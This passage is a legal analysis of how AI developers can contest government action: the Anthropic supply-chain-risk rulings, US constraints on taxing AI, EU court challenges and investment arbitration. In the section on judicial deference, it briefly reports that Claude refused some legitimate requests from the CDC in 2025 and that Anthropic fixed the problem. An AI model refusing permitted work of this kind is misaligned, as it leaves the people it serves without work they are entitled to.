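On free speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the department had still given it a large contract. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating.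 It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as rhetoric that seldom helps a court judge whether an official's action is lawful.

The due process claim failed because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then let it object. The 2018 act normally requires notice before an exclusion, but allows later notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The department considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

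Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, so she did not reach the free speech claim. She thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own record pointed to a different kind of threat.

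### Why the courts disagreed

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The orders of 27 February and the designation under section 3252 | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is Anthropic a risk? | No, because it refused openly and had no plan to sabotage anything | Yes, because it can restrict what Claude does |
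| Motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to the refused term |
| Notice | Required before the government acted | Sufficient afterwards |
| Deference to the department | Limited, because officials gave no specific reason to expect sabotage | Strong on national security judgements |
| Result | Measures invalid, though the department may buy elsewhere | Exclusion valid |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. A judge could reasonably decide that Anthropic is not an "adversary" but still falls under "any person". However, both laws use the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it. That makes Henderson's narrower reading of "manipulate" at least as plausible as the majority's.

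Deference affected how the judges saw the facts. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin thought this unimportant because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the department before 27 February that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority, apparently looking at the same events, was willing to let the department treat them as warnings. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". This opacity is a good reason to be cautious about any language model, but a weaker reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

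The difference between the statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, because the First Amendment applies equally to both. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the department would have stopped using Claude even if Amodei had said nothing in public. It is much weaker evidence of why Hegseth tried to stop companies such as an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in their civilian business. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain that, because Hegseth's wider ban was not part of its case. The exclusion may therefore have been mainly a response to the refusal, and the wider ban mainly a punishment. But this doesn't fully reconcile the rulings, because Lin also found that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

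The combined effect is that Anthropic can compete for work at other agencies and do ordinary business with defence contractors, while the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The Justice Department had told Lin's court that, even under section 3252, contractors could use Claude for other customers and, under a general licence, to write software for the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. That restriction was far narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

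### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce those laws, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses adds a second set of rules, and the military may discover in the middle of an operation that the two sides read those rules differently. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed having officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. Even a company with excellent judgement should not have that role in a battle.

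The demand also applied to other AI companies, because Hegseth had ordered the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Declining to renew Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude, because other contractors build it into products they sell to the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

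Anthropic answers that it set limits on its own product, as engineers do when they certify a bridge for a certain weight, and never claimed a say in military decisions. The department could buy a different model, and Hegseth himself told the company that many other vendors had raised no such concerns. The word "lawful" also doesn't settle the matter if the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. A government could legally buy location records and other personal data one by one, then use a model to combine them into a file on every citizen.

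Anthropic also has a strong argument that the measures will deter other suppliers from refusing the government. A company can weigh the loss of the department's business against its reasons for refusing, but if refusal gets it officially labeled a security risk, few companies will refuse anything, and the government will seldom hear that a system is not ready. Thirty-eight people working on AI at major companies told Lin's court that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's dangers.

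The government's argument justifies requiring suppliers to allow all lawful uses and buying elsewhere if they refuse. It also justifies removing Claude from weapons and intelligence systems, including those that contractors build. It does not justify threatening a contractor's unrelated business, because that gives the military no more control over its own operations. The problem with the D.C. Circuit's ruling is that it lets the department do something reasonable by using a label meant for saboteurs. Congress could avoid this by creating a separate power to exclude products with unacceptable contract terms, without calling the supplier a security risk.

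### Appeals and open questions

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

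The government also appealed Lin's preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the two appeals courts disagree about why the government acted, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the dispute.

Neither court decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, or whether designing a model is a form of speech. Both courts treated Amodei's public advocacy as protected, which was never in much doubt. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's separate claims that the government had discriminated against the company's expression because of its content and viewpoint.

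Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, a set of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. Under *Moody*, Anthropic could argue that the constitution is an editorial choice, and the government could answer that it is a product specification. Winning that argument would make it much easier for Anthropic to resist an order to retrain Claude. Anthropic still could not make the department buy the model, because the government has wide freedom to choose which expression it pays for. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let a federal arts agency consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, although a law that punished artists under such a vague standard would probably have been unconstitutional.

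## Fighting taxes and levies

A government that cannot order a developer to do something may still be able to tax that developer. A tax does not restrict what the company can build or sell, but American law makes taxes harder to block in advance than almost any other form of control.

### Pay first, sue later

Two federal statutes keep judges from suspending taxes. The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 bars suits "for the purpose of restraining the assessment or collection of any tax" owed to the federal government. The Tax Injunction Act of 1937 stops federal trial courts from blocking a state tax if the state's courts offer an adequate remedy. Governments need steady income, and one injunction could upset a year's budget.

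To challenge a tax, a company usually has to pay it, ask the tax agency for a refund and sue if the agency refuses. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, might be quicker to test in court than most. When a federal tax falls on many separate transactions, courts generally let a company pay it on one of them and sue over that payment, though the government can keep collecting it on the others.

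The two acts do not cover every rule connected with a tax. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), a tax adviser challenged a requirement to report certain insurance arrangements to the Internal Revenue Service. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because it concerned the reporting requirement, even though a tax penalty enforced that requirement. A developer could probably also challenge in advance a rule that required it to log and report every customer's token use.

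A federal charge can lose the protection of the Anti-Injunction Act if Congress doesn't call it a tax. Congress called the charge for going without health insurance a "penalty", so in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Supreme Court heard the challenge before anyone had paid. It then upheld the charge under Congress's power to tax. For state charges, judges look at more than the label. Under *Chamber of Commerce v. Lierman* (2024), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, they ask who imposed the charge, who pays it and what the money is for. In 2011 the same court let a power company sue over a county's charge on carbon emissions, which fell on a single plant and looked like a punishment. A state levy designed to apply to only one frontier developer would be vulnerable in the same way.

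Arguing that a tax is a taking seldom helps. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court repeated that taxes are not takings, since a government that had to compensate people for taxing them could raise no money. Even a ruinous rate can be lawful. In *Magnano v. Hamilton* (1934), the Court upheld a Washington state tax of 15 cents a pound on margarine, although the seller said it would destroy the business.

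### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

The main technology precedent began in 2021, when Maryland became the first state to tax revenue from digital advertising. The state expected about $250 million a year for its schools, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). The tax applied to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million from digital advertising in Maryland. It covered only the Maryland advertising revenue, but the rate rose with worldwide revenue: 2.5% up to $1 billion, 5% up to $5 billion, 7.5% up to $15 billion and 10% above that. A company that sold $10 million of digital advertising in Maryland could therefore owe from $250,000 to $1 million, depending on its worldwide revenue.

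The US Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and other trade associations sued in federal court before Maryland's digital advertising tax took effect. In January 2024 the Fourth Circuit held that the Tax Injunction Act barred three of their four claims. The court reasoned that the charge was a tax because the legislature had imposed it, many companies would pay it and the money would go to public education. Subsidiaries of Comcast and Verizon had sued in state court, and a county judge declared the tax unconstitutional in 2022. Maryland's highest court threw out that decision the next year because the companies had not first used the state's tax procedures. After three years of lawsuits, there was still no valid ruling on whether the tax was legal.

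The trade associations' fourth claim survived because it did not concern the tax itself. Maryland had forbidden companies to pass on the cost to advertisers through "a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". In the Fourth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* (2025), Judge Julius Richardson wrote that this was a ban on speech. Maryland said it wanted the companies to bear the cost, but it had conceded that they could recover all of it by raising prices. The ban therefore only hid the reason for the increase, and it failed even intermediate review. A legislature that taxes AI should expect a similar ban to fail. If it imposed a 3% levy, a developer could add 60 cents to a $20 subscription and label the charge "AI levy", so that customers who objected could complain to their representatives.

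Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock took the slower route of paying the tax for 2022, applying for refunds and appealing when the state refused. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, which is an administrative agency despite its name, ruled for them in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland*. It held that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the dormant Commerce Clause and due process, and ordered a refund with interest.

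The rulings apply only to those three companies, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026), so others must pursue their own claims. Maryland had 30 days to ask an ordinary court to review the decisions, and its comptroller, Brooke Lierman, said she would keep defending the tax, as MSLaw's *All Quiet on the Digital Front* reports. The state had collected about $535.5 million by the end of July and had not spent it, according to Avalara's *Maryland digital ad tax struck down* (2026).

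The companies won five years after the tax passed, and Maryland held their money for most of that time. The delay is an annoyance for Apple or Google, but a smaller developer that is borrowing to pay for chips could be hurt more by the delay than by the tax, and a refund years later might not repair the damage.

### Taxing online services but not their offline rivals

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, bars states and cities from imposing a "discriminatory" tax on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if it applies to an online transaction but not generally to "similar" goods or services that people buy in other ways. Developers sell almost everything online, so the act matters more to them than to most industries, though it does not restrict taxes imposed by Congress.

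Maryland taxed banner advertisements on websites but had no statewide tax on billboards, newspaper advertisements or television commercials. The state's expert argued that digital advertising is different because software buys, places and adjusts it automatically. The Maryland Tax Court gave most weight to purpose, reasoning in its *Peacock Final Order* that all advertising tries to get people to do something, usually to buy, and that differences in technology do not change this.

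Other courts have paid more attention to how a service works. ADP, a payroll company, once processed its customers' payrolls by hand and later rented them software that did most of the work. Arizona taxed the software but not the manual service, and in *ADP v. Arizona Department of Revenue* (2023) a state appeals court allowed this because automation, not the internet, had changed what ADP sold. A Washington court reached a similar result in 2020 when it compared an online research library with research by human analysts.

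If a state taxed legal advice from a chatbot but not from lawyers, the developer could argue under Maryland's approach that a client wants help with a contract in either case. Under Arizona's approach, the state could answer that a machine now does work that a person used to do, which is true of most AI services. A developer would have a better case if the state taxed a model that customers use over the internet but not the same model installed on their own computers, because only the method of delivery would differ.

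The act may also be vulnerable. Maryland argued that Congress was giving orders to state legislatures, which the Supreme Court forbade in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting. The Tax Court replied that Congress has full power over interstate commerce but not over college gambling. That answer is weak because the justices said in *Murphy* that Congress could regulate sports betting directly. A better answer is that the act gives online businesses a right against discriminatory taxes, much as the 1978 airline law gives airlines a right to set their own fares.

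The industry wants stronger protection. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* discusses a model bill that opposes discriminatory local taxes on AI and urges Congress not to impose federal ones. The bill comes from ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators.

### Worldwide revenue and local taxes

Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state tax on interstate business must meet four conditions. The activity must have a substantial connection with the state, the state may tax only its fair share of the activity, the tax may not discriminate against interstate trade, and the tax must be fairly related to what the state provides. The first condition is now easy to meet because, since *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a state can tax sales by a company that has no office or staff there.

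The Maryland Tax Court thought the rising rates took more than a fair share, because a company's tax could quadruple because it grew in Texas or France. It also found discrimination, since perhaps only one Maryland company was large enough to pay. The second reason is weaker. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on petrol stations run by oil producers even though every producer was based outside the state. In 2021 Washington State's highest court upheld an extra 1.2% tax on the in-state revenue of banks whose groups earned at least $1 billion a year worldwide. An appeals court might therefore accept a threshold based on worldwide revenue but reject rates that keep rising with that revenue.

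Other states have copied parts of the Maryland tax. *Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026) lists a 10% tax on targeted advertising in Illinois and a 4.7% one in Utah, both due to start on 1 January 2027. It also describes attempts to avoid the Internet Tax Freedom Act by calling a charge a fee. This is risky because the Tax Injunction Act protects only taxes from federal court injunctions. If a state persuades a court that its charge on AI companies is a fee, it may avoid the Internet Tax Freedom Act but lose that protection.

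### Ink, paper and cable television

Free speech protections limit both state and federal taxes. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax but imposed a special tax on the ink and paper they used. The first $100,000 of supplies each year was exempt, so in 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the company behind the *Minneapolis Star* and *Tribune* paid about two thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star* (1983) without finding that Minnesota had meant to punish anyone. A legislature can threaten a few newspapers with a special tax and hardly anyone else will object, whereas it has to answer to every business if it taxes them all.

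Eight years later, in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court upheld Arkansas's extension of its general 4% sales tax to cable television, even though the state exempted newspapers and some magazines. Seven justices saw no danger of censorship because the tax already covered nearly all goods and many services, about a hundred cable operators would pay it, and it did not depend on what they broadcast. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the majority opinions in both cases. Together, they allow a government to tax some speakers more than others unless it singles out the press, picks a small group or taxes according to content.

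Exemptions often make a tax vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Court struck down a sales tax on general magazines because religious, professional, trade and sports magazines did not pay it. Maryland made a similar mistake by exempting companies "primarily" engaged in news. The Maryland Tax Court held that the exemption violated the First Amendment because officials had to judge what counts as news, and it suggested a nonprofit exemption as a safer way to help local papers.

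A company that wins this argument may still have to pay the tax. The court noted that Maryland had added the exemption after passing the tax, and thought a judge could probably remove the exemption and keep the tax. Peacock would then owe the same amount as before, and news companies would have to pay the tax too.

A court could uphold an AI tax or strike it down, depending partly on how broad it is. A tax on all AI services would resemble the Arkansas tax in breadth, since it would cover software that writes code, controls robots or checks invoices. A tax only on general-purpose chatbots with more than 100 million users would be closer to the ink and paper tax, because it would fall on a handful of companies whose main product is text. Statements by legislators could make such a tax harder to defend, especially if they complained about a chatbot's political views while voting to tax it.

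### Taxes on tokens, electricity and shares

A tax on profits would now raise little from the companies that build the best-known models. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Most new proposals therefore tax what AI companies sell, use or own.

Some proposals would tax the use of AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends a surcharge on running models, collected when a customer buys the service. A bill in Congress would tax tokens to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly would use technology taxes to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon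 Fund'*, 2026). His bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). That measures the size of a file, not the work a computer does on it. The tax on a short question that keeps a model reasoning for an hour could therefore be lower than the tax on a photograph, and companies would sue over what should count as a unit.

Electricity is easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and owe $87.6 million. Such a tax has little to do with speech and needs no definition of AI. Senator Ron Wyden has also proposed taxing data centres and limiting their existing tax benefits, according to Gordon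 and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. Ending a tax break for future years is probably the government's safest option in court, because a company has no general right to keep one.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill carries much more legal risk. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put that stock in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on owning property is the usual example. Two states with equal populations would have to contribute the same amount, even if people in one owned a hundred times as much AI stock. People in the other state would face a rate a hundred times higher, which makes such a tax practically unworkable.

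The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but the Supreme Court has not settled what counts as income. Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in an Indian company that reinvested its profits and never paid them a dividend. A 2017 law taxed American shareholders on such profits, and the Moores owed about $15,000. They paid and sued for a refund. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), seven justices ruled against them. The majority reasoned that the company had received the income and that Congress could tax its shareholders on it. It expressly did not rule on taxes on wealth or on increases in the value of property. Four justices, in two separate opinions, thought that a gain must be realised before Congress can tax it as income.

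A tax on half the value of a company's stock does not depend on anyone's income, so Sanders can draw little support from *Moore*. His supporters could call the tax an excise, which is a tax on an activity, in this case doing business as a large AI company. The developer could answer that the government is taking part of the company itself. If it had to pay in shares rather than cash, it would also cite *Horne*, in which the government had demanded raisins. But precedent firmly supports a tax on revenue. In *Spreckels Sugar Refining v. McClain* (1904), the Court upheld a federal tax on sugar and oil refiners' gross receipts above $250,000 a year as an excise, which Congress did not have to divide among the states by population.

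Congress can also make tax changes retroactive for a short period. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Court let it cancel an estate tax deduction about a year after an executor had relied on it. Justice O'Connor warned that a much longer period would raise serious constitutional doubts. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices blocked a law that made a former coal company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier, though they did not agree on the reason. A windfall tax on AI companies, like those governments have imposed on oil companies, should therefore start with the current year's profits rather than those of the whole AI boom.

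### A 3% levy, claim by claim

Suppose a legislature imposes a 3% levy on AI revenue above $1 billion a year. A developer earns $20 billion from AI worldwide, $12 billion of it in the US and $2 billion in one large state, but spends more than it earns.

If Congress imposed the levy on American revenue, the developer would owe 3% of $11 billion, or $330 million. If the state imposed it on revenue from its own residents, the developer would owe 3% of $1 billion, or $30 million. If the state, like Maryland, used worldwide revenue to decide who pays and then taxed all in-state revenue, the developer would owe $60 million. It would owe the levy despite its losses, so it would have a good reason to sue.

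| Claim | Likely result | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The court should block the levy before anyone pays | Fails if the levy is a real tax | Let the tax department collect it and spend the money on public services |
| It is a taking | Fails | Collect cash, not shares or computing time |
| It singles out speakers | Probably fails if all AI services pay; strong if only chatbots do | Cover every kind of AI service, with no exemptions based on content |
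| It discriminates against online services (state levy only) | Uncertain | Tax the comparable offline services too |
| It reaches business in other states (state levy only) | Strong if the rate rises with worldwide revenue, uncertain if only the threshold depends on it | Use in-state revenue for both |
| It is a direct tax (federal levy only) | Fails | Keep the levy on revenue, not on shares or the value of models |
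| It is retroactive | Fails for the current year, stronger for earlier ones | Tax only future revenue |
| "AI revenue" is unclear | May reduce the bill | Say how to divide the price of mixed products |

The free speech claim is a closer call than the table shows. A $1 billion threshold would exempt nearly every company in the industry, much as Minnesota's $100,000 allowance exempted nearly every newspaper. The government could reply that the threshold depends on a company's size, not on the content of a model's output, and that much of the revenue comes from products such as coding tools. Lowering the threshold would strengthen the government's case, because more companies would have to pay and would resist an unfair increase.

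The dispute over definitions would probably last longest. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes how hard it is to define even a token for tax purposes. If a company sells office software with a built-in AI assistant for $30 a month, it has an incentive to attribute only $1 of that to AI, while the tax department might say $15. In Maryland, the company would have the advantage because courts there resolve any ambiguity in a tax law in the taxpayer's favour.

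To avoid the Internet Tax Freedom Act altogether, a state might have to tax lawyers, accountants and translators along with the AI services that compete with them. This change would best protect a state levy, but it is also the hardest to pass. Megally and colleagues expect political obstacles, and they are probably right, since members of those professions are well organised and vote locally. A state that taxes only AI services should at least leave the money unspent until the refund cases end, as Maryland did.

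## European courts, investment treaties and the record of oil, mining and tobacco

Outside the United States, a developer can ask EU judges to annul a decision by an EU institution. Some treaties also let a foreign company claim damages from a government before private arbitrators, a procedure called investor-state arbitration. EU judges seldom award money, while arbitrators usually award money instead of cancelling the measure. Oil and mining companies have won billions of dollars through arbitration.

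### Challenging an EU decision

In an action for annulment, a company asks the General Court in Luxembourg to cancel an act of an EU institution. It has about two months to file, and the loser can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it, such as a fine, but it can rarely challenge legislation directly because it must show that the law affects it differently from everyone else. So a developer that objects to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, normally has to wait for a decision under the Act and then argue that the provision behind it is invalid, or persuade a national court to ask the Court of Justice whether the provision is valid.

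Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act (DSA) only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated its shop as a very large online platform in 2023. The DSA puts extra duties on these platforms and on search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Amazon argued that the DSA violated its freedom to conduct a business, its property, its freedom of expression and other rights. The General Court rejected every argument in November 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *DSA* (2025).

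The main test in such cases is proportionality. A measure must be suited to a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. Judges give the EU's legislators "broad discretion" over economic rules and look only for a manifest error, which makes their review closer to American rational-basis review than to strict scrutiny. The General Court accepted that the DSA could cost Amazon a lot of money and require complex technical work, but still found the burden justified by the risks large platforms pose. It quickly rejected the property claim because administrative duties do not deprive owners of their platforms. EU judges are stricter when a law invades ordinary people's privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an entire directive that made telecoms companies store records of their customers' communications.

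Suing does not suspend the decision being challenged. To get a suspension, a company must show a plausible case, serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and interests that outweigh the public's. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. Amazon briefly won a suspension of its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it on the Commission's appeal. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that Pornhub and XVideos asked for the same relief and failed. A developer that could get a preliminary injunction in California might therefore have to obey a similar rule in Europe for years while its case is pending.

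### ByteDance and the burden of proof

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds thresholds for size and number of users for long enough. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, exceeded them, and the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance sued in November and asked the General Court to suspend the designation, but the court refused on 9 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application*.

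ByteDance lost the case itself that July. It had argued that most of its market value came from China, that many TikTok users also used rival apps, and that TikTok was a challenger whose best features Meta and Google had copied. The judges answered that a high global value shows a company has the resources to exploit a large European audience, and that TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram despite the copying. The Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but none affected the result, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024).

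ByteDance appealed. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that at the hearing its lawyer said 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also use several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups may still depend on TikTok. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the parts of the appeal he was asked to consider. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The company would also have to present all its evidence when it notifies the Commission that it has passed the thresholds. Schrepel objects that ordinary competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies bring new evidence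 to court.

### A fee annulled but still payable

Large platforms also pay the Commission an annual fee for their own supervision under the DSA, based partly on their number of users. For Meta and TikTok, the fee was 0.05% of worldwide net income, according to Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok win EU legal battle over Digital Services Act fee* (2025). Both companies challenged how the Commission counted users.

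Meta and TikTok won their challenge to the Digital Services Act fee on 10 September 2025. The General Court held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can veto. Instead, the Commission had attached it to the individual decisions that set each company's fee. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, so they kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to let the Commission adopt the method properly. Both companies still owed the fee, and Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

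An AI regulator funded by the companies it supervises could also survive this kind of mistake if the court gave it time to fix it. A bigger weakness of this funding model for AI is that the DSA caps the fee at 0.05% of profit. OpenAI came under the DSA's strictest rules in 2026, but a company that makes a loss owes no fee, however many people use its product.

### A fine annulled because the wrong regulator imposed it

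OpenAI has already won one European case. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and of failing to report a data breach or check users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

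A company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings. The Garante kept the part of the case about violations it considered already complete and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. In March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision, holding that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision when the Dublin office was recognised. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

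If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer under investigation in one EU country can change its regulator by setting up in another. That weakens national regulators, although the Irish authority can still take up the complaints. OpenAI also got better temporary relief than Amazon or ByteDance. The Rome court had suspended the fine in 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

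The Garante's decision was the only final one under the GDPR in Europe on the period when generative AI reached the public, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Within days of the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon. The court largely accepted that Amazon had violated the GDPR, but annulled the fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. European regulators lose more often over fines and procedure than over whether a law is valid.

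### What developers could challenge next

The AI Act has given developers little to challenge in court. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) knew of only two Court of Justice cases that relied directly on the Act as of May 2026. In both, a national court asked about Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions. Neither case challenges the Act. The law firm Arendt notes in *AI Act* that the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and that its guidelines do not bind developers, so a court would probably refuse to review either.

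That will change when the Commission starts making decisions about particular models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. A developer can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, and the Digital Markets Act uses the same phrase. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, a developer will probably have to present a very strong case at the start. That could be difficult, because the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The developer may not have finished training the model by then, let alone testing it.

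ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may lead to an earlier dispute. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed it as a very large search engine, the first chatbot so designated, and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, far above the threshold. It could argue that ChatGPT is mostly not a search engine, but it has treated ChatGPT as one in its transparency reports since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI's stronger argument would be about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

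Musk's companies are already in court over a DSA fine. In December 2025 the Commission fined his social network X €120 million and held Musk and several of his companies jointly liable as a single economic unit. One of them, X.AI Holdings, complains that the decision makes it pay for conduct that predates it, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The case concerns X rather than any AI model. But fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 3% under the AI Act for general-purpose models, so the maximum depends heavily on which companies' turnover counts. The American government has asked to intervene on Musk's side, arguing that the Commission is extending liability to companies with no connection to the service, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought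 by X Corp* (2026).

### How investor-state arbitration works

Countries sign investment treaties to reassure foreign companies that their assets will be safe. A typical claim goes through six stages:

1. **Treaty.** The country that hosts the investment and the investor's home country must have a treaty in force that allows arbitration.
2. **Investor and investment.** The claimant must have the right nationality, which for a company often means only the place of incorporation, and must own something in the host country. A well-chosen treaty can get round some obstacles. A businessman named Okuashvili could not sue Georgia at the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, because he had Georgian nationality. He used a clause in the UK–Georgia treaty that promised treatment as good as other investors received, and claimed the wider choice of tribunals in a treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg,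 according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different*.
3. **Breach.** The usual claims are expropriation and a denial of "fair and equitable treatment". Expropriation covers seizure and measures that destroy nearly all of an investment's value. Fair and equitable treatment is broader, and can cover arbitrary decisions or a broken promise that led the company to invest.
4. **Tribunal.** Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and they or the parties choose a third to preside. Many treaties do not require the investor to try local courts first.
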